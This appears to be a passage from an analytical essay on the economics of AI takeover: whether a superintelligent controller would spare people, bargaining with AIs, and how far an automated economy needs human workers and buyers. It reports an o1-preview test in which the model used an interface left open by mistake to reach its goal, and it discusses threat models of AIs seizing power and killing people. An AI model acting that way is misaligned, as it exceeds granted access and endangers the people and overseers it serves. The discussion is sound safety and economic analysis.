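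This shows that almost any AI would have some use for more resources, but not that it would do whatever it takes to get them. Another sensor on the car might raise the AI's confidence by one part in a trillion, and even a faint reluctance to harm people would outweigh that gain.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to have this reluctance. They point out that many people like chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and timber. They add that an AI wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the universe, since it could take both. It would start on Earth, so even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems might make the planet uninhabitable on its way to them. It could also see people as a threat, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

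### The sunlight argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence with no wish to spare the Earth wouldn't do so just because it would lose little energy. He is answering some technology enthusiasts who say the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it.

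People could live on much less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. People's total energy use is about 25 times as high. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, because an AI would have a reason to keep people alive only if it cared about them, and then it could do so even in a small solar system.

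Could people pay for the sunlight by trading? Under comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes all 60 buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

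The theory assumes that Freedonia can't take Sylvania's land. If it could, it would compare the one hour it saves by trading with everything its own workers could produce on that land. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model likewise trades only while it gains more by trading than by seizing. Similarly, after cars arrived, many horses could still pull carts, but their work was worth less than the hay they ate.

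Yudkowsky also doubts that every superintelligence would be content with a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a more energetic one to do its work.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to the claim that the solar system's size would protect people. It depends on the assumption that the AI doesn't care about people, which Yudkowsky defends separately.

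### The price of sparing people

On the scale of the solar system, supporting people would cost almost nothing. In the first years of an automated economy, it would cost a great deal. To match Binder's figure for American consumption today, assume that the controller sets aside goods worth 80% of the economy's starting net output every year and reinvests everything else. With V at 0.8 and a starting capital stock of 1, the stock after t years is

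K = 0.8 + 0.2 × e^(0.8t)

The 0.8 is the part of the stock that works permanently for people, and the remaining fifth is free to multiply. That fifth needs two years to grow fivefold and match the whole original stock. The economy therefore ends up on the same path as one that gives people nothing, but about two years behind. An allowance that grew with the economy would be far more expensive:

| What people receive each year | Time until output is 1,024 times as large (ten doublings) | People's share of net output by then | Goods they receive by then (initial allowance = 1) |
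|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 years | 0 | 0 |
| 80% of the starting net output | 10.7 years | 0.08% | 1 |
| 80% of that year's net output | 43 years | 80% | 1,024 |

A controller would lose two years by leaving people at their present standard of living, and nearly 35 by sharing its growth with them in full. It might therefore care enough about people to keep them comfortable but not enough to make them rich.

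The price of the fixed allowance also depends on when the controller becomes free to stop paying it:

| Size of the economy at that point (start = 1) | Allowance as a share of net output | Delay from continuing to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 years |
| 8 | 10% | 7 weeks |
| 32 | 2.5% | 12 days |
| 1,024 | 0.08% | 9 hours |

If a controller gave any weight to the resources people use, its reason to abandon them would be strongest in the first few years. Once the economy had doubled ten times, keeping the survivors alive would take only a tiny share of its output.

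These calculations use the one-sector model, in which a single kind of machine makes excavators and bread equally well, V never changes, and new machines start work at once. In a real economy, a bakery could not be turned into a steel mill, so the controller would gain less from cutting people off at the start than in the model. It would gain more if V were lower. At 0.4, the full allowance would delay growth by four years instead of two.

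The model also leaves out what it would take to keep the Earth habitable, which would increase as the economy grew. Waste heat from nuclear plants would overheat the planet before the economy had grown a thousandfold, so a controller that wanted to protect people would have to stop expanding on Earth early and move into space with less industry. If it left with a sixteenth of the industry it could otherwise have built, it would be four doublings behind, or about 3.5 years with V at 0.8.

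### Would slight concern be enough?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so he thinks the important question is whether it would care about people even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies willingly spend more than that on many causes that bring them no material benefit, such as protecting the environment. Christiano still thinks an AI takeover has about an even chance of killing billions, mainly because AIs might fight one another or because killing people might help them seize power.

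*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses similar reasoning to give rough probabilities for what would happen to people if AIs that defy their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. Keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The essay gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they cared or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them. It puts the overall chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%, with industrial expansion accounting for 15 percentage points, and expects about half of all people to die. These numbers are personal guesses, and the essay describes itself as low-effort notes.

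A one-month delay is much shorter than the two years in the one-sector model. With V at 0.8, it would cover an allowance of only 6% of starting net output. For a month to cover the full 80%, the economy would have to double every 13 days. The one-month estimate therefore requires much faster growth, a smaller allowance or an economy already much larger than today's.

The essay lists impatience as one reason slight concern might fail. If the controller discounted future benefits by 3% a year, a two-year delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to gain by almost 6%. Its discount rate would have to be below about 0.001% a year for even a one-month delay to reduce that value by less than a millionth.

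There is also a dispute about what it means to care slightly. A reader of the essay objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples but buys only peaches. Whether an AI would behave like this depends on the shape of its preferences. Let x be the share of resources it keeps, 1 − x the share it gives to people, and w the small weight it places on them:

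- If it maximises (1 − w)x + w(1 − x), it gives people nothing unless w is above one half.
- If it maximises (1 − w) ln x + w ln(1 − x), it gives people exactly the share w.

In the logarithmic case, each extra unit is worth less the more a side already has, so people get something even if their weight is tiny. The essay's author replied that caring slightly, in the ordinary sense, means being willing to make small sacrifices. Few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even if they generally preferred more resources. This is a fair description of people, but it's unclear whether training would give an AI such preferences.

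Even an AI with logarithmic preferences could let people starve if it divided each year's output separately. A billionth of today's world output is about $100,000. With V at 0.8, a billionth of output would take 26 years to grow enough to pay for the 80% allowance. An AI that cared only slightly about people could save them only if it treated all its future resources as a single budget and spent people's share first.

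Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI's concern for people would have to be of exactly the right kind. They imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, much as nature lovers might remove the cruellest parasites from the wild.

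Some of these examples end in extinction, but in others people survive with plenty of goods and little freedom. The examples are a strong warning that an AI that cares slightly about people might not give them a good life. They are weaker as predictions of how an AI would divide output, because several of these AIs would still spend something on people.

### Bargaining while people are still useful

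People might secure a share of the output while their labor is still needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that superintelligences would use the human economy at first. They would pay millions of people to build factories in special economic zones, and could watch unskilled workers through their phones and coach them at every step. Robots would later do most of the work. He expects the default path to end in an AI takeover and human extinction, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people.

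People would therefore buy goods with their wages in the years when supporting them would slow growth the most. If the economy had grown eightfold by the time robots could replace the last workers, continuing to support everyone would delay growth by only seven weeks.

But workers paid only in wages would have no leverage over the controller once it stopped hiring. They would need an asset that kept its value, such as shares in the factories, but a controller that expected to seize the factories later could promise shares freely.

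In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed a way to make such promises more reliable. He would train superintelligent systems to be very risk-averse, pay them for their work, and create institutions that let people make credible contracts with them.

For example, an AI could accept a contract that gave it 1% of all resources, or try to seize everything, with a 50% chance of success and only 0.1% left if it failed. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would try to seize everything. If its η were 2, so that each doubling of its resources brought half the benefit of the last, it would accept the contract. It would break the contract once its chance of success rose above about 90%, unless people offered more. With a 99% chance of success, it would want at least 9% of everything, and with a 99.9% chance, it would want half. Risk aversion would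 delay a takeover, but people's share would keep shrinking as the AI grew stronger.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers start by satisfying any unintended but harmless wants an AI may have, such as a high score from a grader. They would do this only if they hadn't caught the AI behaving dangerously and if satisfying the wants didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. Refusing could needlessly make a cooperative relationship hostile. This approach would work best for an AI with only a few modest wants. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one unlimited preference is enough to cause the main problem, satisfying the modest ones wouldn't solve it.

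A controller has the most reason to fear people during the years when they have the most to bargain with. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a weaker AI would kill a larger fraction of people, because it would find it harder to secure power otherwise. The essay's guess is that the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of people even if industrial expansion spared humanity.

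### A controller that works for people

A well-aligned controller, whose goals match human flourishing, would treat goods for people as the purpose of the economy. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner call this outcome "cornucopia" in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Such a controller would accept a two-year delay in order to feed everyone. Whether people had enough food and medicine in the early years would be a better sign of its aims than the share of output it reinvested. However, an indifferent controller that still needed workers would feed them too.

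Growiec and Prettner argue that such a controller would be hard to build, for several reasons. People don't know exactly what they want, especially in a world with very different technology, so they rely on imperfect measures of success such as GDP. A controller told to maximise GDP could reinvest everything, because new machines count towards GDP just as medicine does. Training might also produce goals that differ from the ones the designers specified. And once an AI had taken control of the economy, people could no longer correct its goals.

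### What an AI system did in a broken test

Yudkowsky cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1-preview as evidence that AI can be persistent and resourceful. The model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had stopped the system from starting. The model scanned the test network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. Through it, the model found the broken system and briefly tried to repair it. When this failed, it started a new copy of the system with a command that printed the text.

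Yudkowsky argues that training a model to solve hard problems also trains it to be persistent, and that companies will keep doing this because persistent models are more profitable. The episode fits instrumental convergence in one respect, because the model used access that nobody had meant to give it when doing so helped with its task. But the task had a definite end, so the test couldn't show whether a model with an open-ended aim would keep gathering resources. The test also didn't require the model to weigh people's welfare against its goal.

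Other behaviour suggests wants that would take fewer resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports various signs that models try to do well by the standards of their training, and a developer could satisfy a wish for high scores with almost no resources. Kind behaviour is also inconclusive, since Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI might act nicely 95% of the time for reasons that would no longer apply once it could reshape the world. None of this behaviour shows how a superintelligence would divide an economy's output.

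### How much risk growth is worth

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept for faster growth after an AI takeover, and how much the planner should pay to avoid that risk. They find that the planner would pay a great deal, even if extinction were unlikely. If no amount of safety spending could remove all the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop the AI at all. With an η of 1 or less, the planner might choose to develop it, but would still spend heavily on safety.

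A small calculation shows why the promise of growth matters so little. Suppose η is 2 and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Unlimited consumption would then make life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, so a planner should refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however high V is. The same planner would accept a permanent cut of almost 6% in everyone's consumption to remove a 1% chance of extinction.

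Growiec and Prettner also consider disasters that come long after a takeover. People might live well for years and then die in an accident, or because the AI had gained a new capability or learned something that changed its plans. They expect a takeover to be irreversible, since AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. A generous allowance in the first decade would therefore not guarantee one in the second, even though by then it would take almost none of the controller's resources.

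## Whether production needs human workers and buyers

A controller could abandon people, or make them wait a decade for goods, only if its economy could run without them. Some people doubt that it could, because they think all production ends in something a person buys, so human wants limit growth. Others think machines could not do all the work, so growth would stop when the economy ran out of human workers.

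### Who would buy a car every other day?

One reader raised the doubt about buyers in a discussion of Binder's growth estimates. The reader argued that companies make things today because someone down the line wants them, so as long as people stayed in control, the economy should grow no faster than their wants. The reader asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month.

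Another reader answered with a thought experiment in which you land on an alien planet and build larger and larger automated factories, as in the computer game *Factorio*. You don't care about the native animals. Your factories can double every month whether or not the animals want the products. If there is something useful where the animals live, you can trade with them, trick them, drive them away or kill them.

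This didn't answer the question, which was about a world where people stay in control. The second reader then suggested that those people might have limitless aims, such as winning an arms race or remaking the world to fit their religion. The first reader agreed that this could happen but didn't think an economy would normally develop this way.

Growth needs someone who wants something from it, but they don't have to want more goods immediately. An owner can order a steel mill now to have a palace in ten years, and until then mines, power plants and machine shops can sell their output to one another. Americans buy about one new car a year for every 21 people. For everyone to buy one every other day, car production would have to be almost 4,000 times as large. Growing that much would take ten years at a V of 0.8, even if the economy reinvested everything. People might have all they wanted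 long before that, but the machines could keep working for some other purpose.

Companies could find buyers without sharing their profits, because owners who kept all the income could spend it on rockets, palaces or more factories. Companies would then make those instead of cheap cars. A sudden fall in ordinary people's spending could cause a slump while industry adjusted, but it wouldn't permanently limit production.

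### Companies that sell only to each other

In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines an economy with no human customers. One company buys steel and makes mining robots, which it sells for money or more steel. Another buys mining robots and makes steel, which it sells for money or more robots. The two could keep trading and expanding until they filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted.

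Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve human wants in the end. A rich person could pay to set up a loop but would have no reason to. People would also be the ultimate shareholders, since even if investment funds owned one another, somebody must have put in the first money.

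As an example of an accident, Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex cites two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed for more than $20 million. That was only an asking price, whereas a real loop of steel and robot production would use up ore and electricity, and its shareholders would eventually want a dividend. Alexander's more plausible suggestion is that a hundred layers of companies might separate a mine from the nearest human customer, with each layer falling slightly short of what the next one wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would be left after a hundred.

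Production could continue in a loop without human buyers, and without anyone causing this by accident, if AIs had aims of their own and money to spend. When a human population grows, the new people buy the extra output as well as help produce it. AIs could do both too, and they wouldn't have to want films or fast cars. Jeff Bezos spends billions of dollars on rockets, and if everyone spent their spare money that way, the economy would make more rockets and fewer films. An AI could spend its earnings on curing cancer or on building paperclip factories throughout a galaxy.

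Critics of this argument reply that companies mostly buy things to make a profit. If every listed company put all its money into rockets with no hope of a return, lenders would panic and the economy would crash. Such a financial crash is a real danger for a market economy, but the factories would still be able to run. Where slavery was legal, food for slaves was a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If owners had freed their slaves and paid them just enough to buy the same food, the food would have counted as consumption and GDP would have risen, although production hadn't changed. Electricity for an AI could likewise be counted as either a production cost or consumption.

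### Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron

Economists argued about a similar loop more than a century ago. Karl Marx had divided industry into a department that makes means of production, such as machines and coal, and another that makes consumer goods. His numerical tables showed how the two could grow together. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky used these tables to argue that industry creates its own market. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg quotes his conclusion that total demand can rise while people consume less. For example, sales of consumer goods might fall from 60 units to 50 from one year to the next, while sales of machinery rise from 40 to 70.

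The Soviet politician and economist Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes an even more extreme case from Tugan-Baranovsky. Machines replace every worker but one, who keeps all the machines running. If the owners choose to consume less, more of the output goes into expansion. Industry uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, year after year, until the minerals run out. This economy is almost fully automated, and its reinvested share is close to one.

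Luxemburg objected that although the tables could be continued forever on paper, they proved nothing about real economies, where somebody had to buy the growing output. The economist Michał Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, explains her objection as a question of why capitalists would invest if they knew there was no final market for what they made. Luxemburg concluded that capitalism could grow only by selling to customers outside it, such as peasants and less developed countries.

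Bukharin objected that every machine is built for a particular use. A larger machine industry equips more textile mills, the mills turn out more cloth, and if nobody buys the cloth, the whole chain collapses. But he conceded that a truly closed circle of coal and iron could never produce too much of everything, because too much iron would mean too little coal. He thought such production would be as useless as paying a worker to spit at the ceiling all day, though he didn't claim that it couldn't work.

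### Why a single planner wouldn't need buyers

Kalecki thought that Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that growth could continue, but not why capitalists would invest enough to sustain it. In Kalecki's example, the capital stock grows by 4% a year and another 3% wears out, so capitalists must invest 7% of the stock each year. They do so because sales have always kept up. If they decide to invest only 6%, investment falls by a seventh, the workers who made the machines lose their jobs and buy less, and sales fall by a seventh too. Companies with unsold goods then cut investment again. Growth may never recover unless something else encourages investment, such as new technology or government orders for weapons.

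Tugan-Baranovsky argued that planners with full information and the power to move workers and capital could avoid a surplus however little people consumed. Kalecki later wrote that capitalists do many things as a class, but "they certainly do not invest as ...". If they did, they might follow Tugan-Baranovsky's path. A controller that ran all of industry could make all investment decisions together. It wouldn't have to guess whether anyone would buy the steel from a new mill, because it would already have decided what to build with it.

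The worry about buyers is more serious if many owners still depend on sales. *Short note on the supermultiplier (2020)* describes a theory in which companies expand only as fast as they expect demand to grow. The economy's growth rate then depends on spending that doesn't add to industrial capacity, such as government purchases and what households buy on credit. If this spending grew by 3% a year, so would the economy, even if its machines could copy themselves much faster. With V at 0.8, companies would reinvest less than 4% of net output.

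A market economy that invested most of its output would also be vulnerable to drops in investment. In the United States today, cutting private investment by a tenth would directly reduce total sales by about 2%. In an economy that invested 90% of its output, the same cut would directly reduce sales by 9%. Owners who wanted rapid growth might therefore need an agreement to keep investing, or a government that bought whatever they didn't.

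A planner could still make mistakes, such as building too many blast furnaces for the available coal. It would also need a reason to produce anything. Tugan-Baranovsky didn't admire the economy in the coal-and-iron example, and Luxemburg quotes a protest against any system that treats people as the means and production as the end.

Luxemburg also gave a reason why an economy run for people might build machines even faster than capitalists do. Suppose a worker works eight hours a day for a daily wage that buys goods that take five hours to make. A machine that takes six hours to make and does the same day's work costs the employer more than the wage, so the employer keeps the worker. A planner who wanted to save labour would build the machine, because six hours of labour would replace eight.

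### What one unautomated task can hold back

A controller that needed no customers might still need workers. If machines take over a share X of the economy's work and do it instantly and for free, but people must still do the rest, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − X) times its old level. For example, if a machine takes over nine hours of a ten-hour job, a person can finish at most ten times as many jobs, because each still takes an hour of human work.

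Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) applies this limit to the United States. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so automating it completely would raise GDP by about 2%. Automating all mental work, perhaps 30% of GDP, would raise it by 43%.

The limit changes if the economy can use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity* quotes a calculation in which unlimited productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by 50%. This assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one half between tasks. If the other tasks produce the same amount as before, the general formula is

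largest possible output = (1 − X)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

The gain would be only 22% if σ were one third and 125% if σ were two thirds. The familiar formula 1/(1 − X) applies when σ is one half.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects that American growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued past patterns of automation. If the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, the paper projects explosive growth, but not until around 2060, when machines would take over the last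 weak links.

These dates are very uncertain. Six weeks before that version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti gave a talk in which full automation led to unlimited income only after about two centuries, according to a Princeton summary (2026). They estimated how quickly tasks were automated in the past by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also objects that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern. Real companies would have a strong incentive to work on whichever tasks were holding them back.

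### Which tasks the loop needs

A weak link matters to an industrial economy only if the industry depends on it. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is necessary for growth, from "accessory" work, which isn't. In this model, an economy with enough computing power automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some accessory jobs indefinitely, but the economy keeps growing and wages shrink towards zero as a share of GDP. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) suggests caring for dementia patients and playing sport as possible examples of accessory jobs.

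A manufacturing engineer made a similar argument in January 2026. The engineer described the economy as a network of industries that supply one another, where part of the network can grow alone if it needs nothing from the parts that don't grow. The 1/(1 − X) limit instead treats the economy as a pipeline in which every part must expand together. Ten times as many machines don't require ten times as many lawsuits or hospital visits. During the Industrial Revolution, factories competed with farms for workers, but farm machinery then freed people to work in factories. An automated core of mines, smelters and machine shops could expand in the same way, buying the few things it couldn't make, such as computer chips.

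A critic replied that the network is too tightly connected to split. Almost everything depends on steel, concrete and copper wire, either directly or through two or three suppliers. To break away, a group of factories in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world. The group would need to be as large as a big country's economy, and by then it would contain most industries and most of their weak links.

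Input-output tables support part of each argument. Rapid industrial growth needs almost no doctors, but it still draws on hundreds of industries, so a small group of factories probably couldn't grow on its own for long. X should therefore measure how much of the work inside the loop can be done by machines. Work inside the loop includes repairing power lines and running chip factories, but not nursing.

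### A limit that can move

The formula also says nothing about how fast an economy would reach its limit. Suppose people must do a fixed share of the loop's work, the whole of today's workforce is available to do it, and the economy reinvests everything with V at 0.8:

| Share of work that needs people | Largest possible economy (now = 1) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 1.5 years |
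| 10% | 10 | 2.9 years |
| 1% | 100 | 5.8 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.6 years |

Automation that was 99% complete could therefore support almost six years of extremely fast growth before a shortage of workers stopped it. This assumes that anyone can do any of the remaining jobs. An economy short of chip engineers couldn't replace them with retired lawyers, so its growth would stop sooner.

The limit also rises as machines learn more tasks. Each time the share of work that needs people halves, the largest possible economy doubles. The economy can double no faster than every ten months, so human labour would hold it back only if the share of work that needs people took longer than ten months to halve.

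Windows on Theory considers a case in which the share of tasks done by humans halves every six months, which would take an industry from half automated to 97% automated in two years. A shortage of workers would then never be the main constraint. But Windows on Theory calls this assumption extremely aggressive, because automation has historically spread slowly and steadily. In a slower case, machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. The human share would then take more than seven years to halve, and once the economy ran short of workers, it could grow by only 10% a year. Growth therefore depends far more on how fast the last tasks are automated than on whether a few human jobs survive.

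### When AI could survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed that AI would be fully self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if everyone on Earth suddenly died. At first, robots would have to repair power plants and data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, build new power plants, cope with pollution from their own factories and find substitutes for scarce materials. Cotra thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

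The journalist Timothy B. Lee is much more doubtful. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He is cautious partly because of what happened with Starship's small delivery robots. They worked well when he saw them on a university campus, but six years later they still weren't everywhere, even though the company had grown much larger. Making them reliable, cheap to repair and profitable took longer than he had expected.

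Cotra thinks the AI in humanoid robots limits them more than their hardware does. If so, better AI could make the robots that companies already build by the thousand or ten thousand much more useful. Lee replies that robot hands are still far clumsier than human hands, which are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Human bodies also repair themselves and can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would cost too much to keep.

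In July 2026, Bayesian Investor judged that fairly ordinary hardware engineering was the main thing holding robots back, and that better software was starting to make up for clumsy hands. Soft and flexible parts remain a problem in factories, where people still install the bundles of wires in cars, for example. Engineers can sometimes avoid such jobs by redesigning the product, such as by replacing loose wires with rigid metal strips or making foam inside a refrigerator instead of fitting a foam sheet. Lee similarly suggests that robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs.

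Workers' knowledge may be as hard to replace as their manual labor. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. AI might also learn to work out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

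Different estimates of how many robots are needed explain some of the disagreement. Cotra thinks that millions might be enough to support a reasonably large AI population, while Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion. Suppose companies make 10,000 useful humanoids in the first year, double production every year, and none of the robots wear out. Making 10 million would take about ten years, 100 million between 13 and 14, and a billion almost 17. Repairs also matter because they affect how long robots last. If each robot lasted only a year, reaching any given number in service would take about one year longer, and if each lasted only a week, almost seven years longer.

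Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would also want to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle to better hands was knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robots made no progress in the next few years, Cotra would expect self-sufficiency to come later.

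Cotra and Lee disagree about how to interpret a shift to more specialised machines. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress, and wants researchers to map every step from mines to chip factories and track how many people AI still depends on. Lee expects companies to find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job with simple machines and hire someone for the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

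Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and thinks that with much more automation the number could fall to thousands, few enough that an AI could recruit or coerce them. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because people would still be needed on site, for example when a robot gets stuck at a mine in Chile. But even 50 million workers would be less than 1% of the people now alive, so a controller that needed them would have no economic reason to feed everyone else.

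## Converting an economy built for consumers

Even if machines could already do every job, a controller that decided to reinvest everything from tomorrow wouldn't have the equipment to do so. Restaurants, homes and shops can't make machine tools, and the industries that can are small. Machinery is only about 1% of American output. Closing the restaurants would free some gas and electricity, but it would yield few extra lathes until more factories were built to make them.

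### Why the share can't jump

The Soviet engineer and economist G. A. Fel'dman published a model of this problem in 1928. Some factories make machines and others make consumer goods. A new machine can go to either kind of factory, but once installed it stays there. Weitzman (1971) writes in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital* that planners in such an economy are "not free to choose the savings rate". The existing factories determine it, and planners can change it only gradually, by deciding where new machines go.

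The quickest way to raise the share is to send every new machine to the factories that make machines. Their output then grows at rate V, while the supply of consumer goods stays level. Weitzman gives the length of this build-up:

build-up time = (1/V) × ln(desired ratio / starting ratio)

The ratio is the production of machines divided by the production of consumer goods. Americans invest about a fifth of what they produce, counting repairs, so their ratio is 1 to 4. With V at 0.8, machines would reach 60% of total output in 2.2 years and 90% in 4.5 years, while production of consumer goods stayed at its current level.

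People would benefit from the build-up fairly soon. *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019) compares what people receive when planners send different shares of new machines to the machine-making factories. Suppose a fifth of the capital makes machines and V is 0.8. If planners send four-fifths of new machines to those factories instead of one-fifth, people will have fewer goods each year for the first four and a half years. After six years, they will have received as much in total as they would have with the one-fifth share, and by year eight they will be getting three times as much a year.

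### Growing from a seed

A controller could also leave the old economy alone and build a new one beside it. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a fixed fraction of GDP, f, into a fully automated sector every year. This sector reinvests all of its own net output, so its capital, K, grows from two sources:

yearly increase in K = V × K + f × GDP

The old economy stays the same size. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old one, which takes

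time to first doubling = (1/V) × ln(1 + V × k / f)

where k is the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The series puts this time at about five years if investors divert 13% of GDP and about twelve if they divert 0.1%. With V at 0.6 and k at 3, for example, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.

A seed 130 times smaller therefore adds only about eight years to the wait, because the new sector soon grows mostly from its own output. V affects the wait more. If V were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the two waits would be 6.9 and 23 years.

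The 13% is roughly the share of GDP that the United States spends on buildings and equipment, including housing. It is a generous upper limit, because the old economy would shrink if nobody replaced what wore out. Only about 5% of GDP is left after those replacements, and a seed of that size would put the first doubling at six years.

The formula also overestimates the time to the first doubling, because it assumes that the new factories need as much capital per dollar of output as today's economy, with all its houses and shops. Capital that grows by 60% a year must produce net output worth 60% of its value, so the new sector would need only about $1.70 of capital per dollar of output. This would bring the first doubling forward by almost a year.

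### Seventy-one industries

Binder also modelled the conversion in more detail, using the American tables for 2017, simplified to 71 industries. A planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build there. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and output must cover inputs, repairs, new capital and everything people consume.

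The planner has to keep consumption of every kind of good at its present level and net exports fixed. It aims to end with the largest possible economy that has the fastest-growing mix of industries. By the turnpike theorem, most other long-term goals would lead to nearly the same path.

The sectors of this economy double at different times. Machinery and metal production double within months, because their present output is tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer, and electricity and gas utilities take the longest, because they are already a large industry with little spare capacity and power plants need a lot of capital. Since every other sector needs energy, the output of utilities is probably the best single measure of the economy's size.

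| How plants run | First doubling of utilities | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now, with free labour | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| As they do now, with priced robots and computing | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock (emergency), with priced robots and computing | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Free robots and computing would save only a few months, so the cost of artificial workers is not what holds the conversion back. Running existing plants day and night would save almost two years on the first doubling alone. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries. That doubling takes 1.1 years in the emergency case, close to the one year that it would take at the full rate. (V is 0.71 in this version of the model, a little lower than the usual 0.79, because the tables are coarser.)

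In the model, the number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Epoch AI's study of the supply of parts for humanoid robots found that companies could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged, so the model's first few years are ambitious but not absurd. By year eight, there would be more than 100 million robots, the minimum that Timothy Lee says AI would need to survive without people.

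### Every stage has to wait

The times in the table assume that new equipment starts work as soon as it exists. If new equipment in every industry took six months to start work, utilities would take 4.1 years to double in the emergency case, and with a one-year delay they would take 5.6 years. Each month of delay sets back the first doubling by about three months. The delays add up because a power plant first needs turbines, the turbine factory first needs machine tools, and the machine-tool factory first needs a building.

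With robots building around the clock, structures might take half a year to come into use and equipment about five weeks. The average delay would then be 0.3 to 0.5 years, and the first doubling would take about four years.

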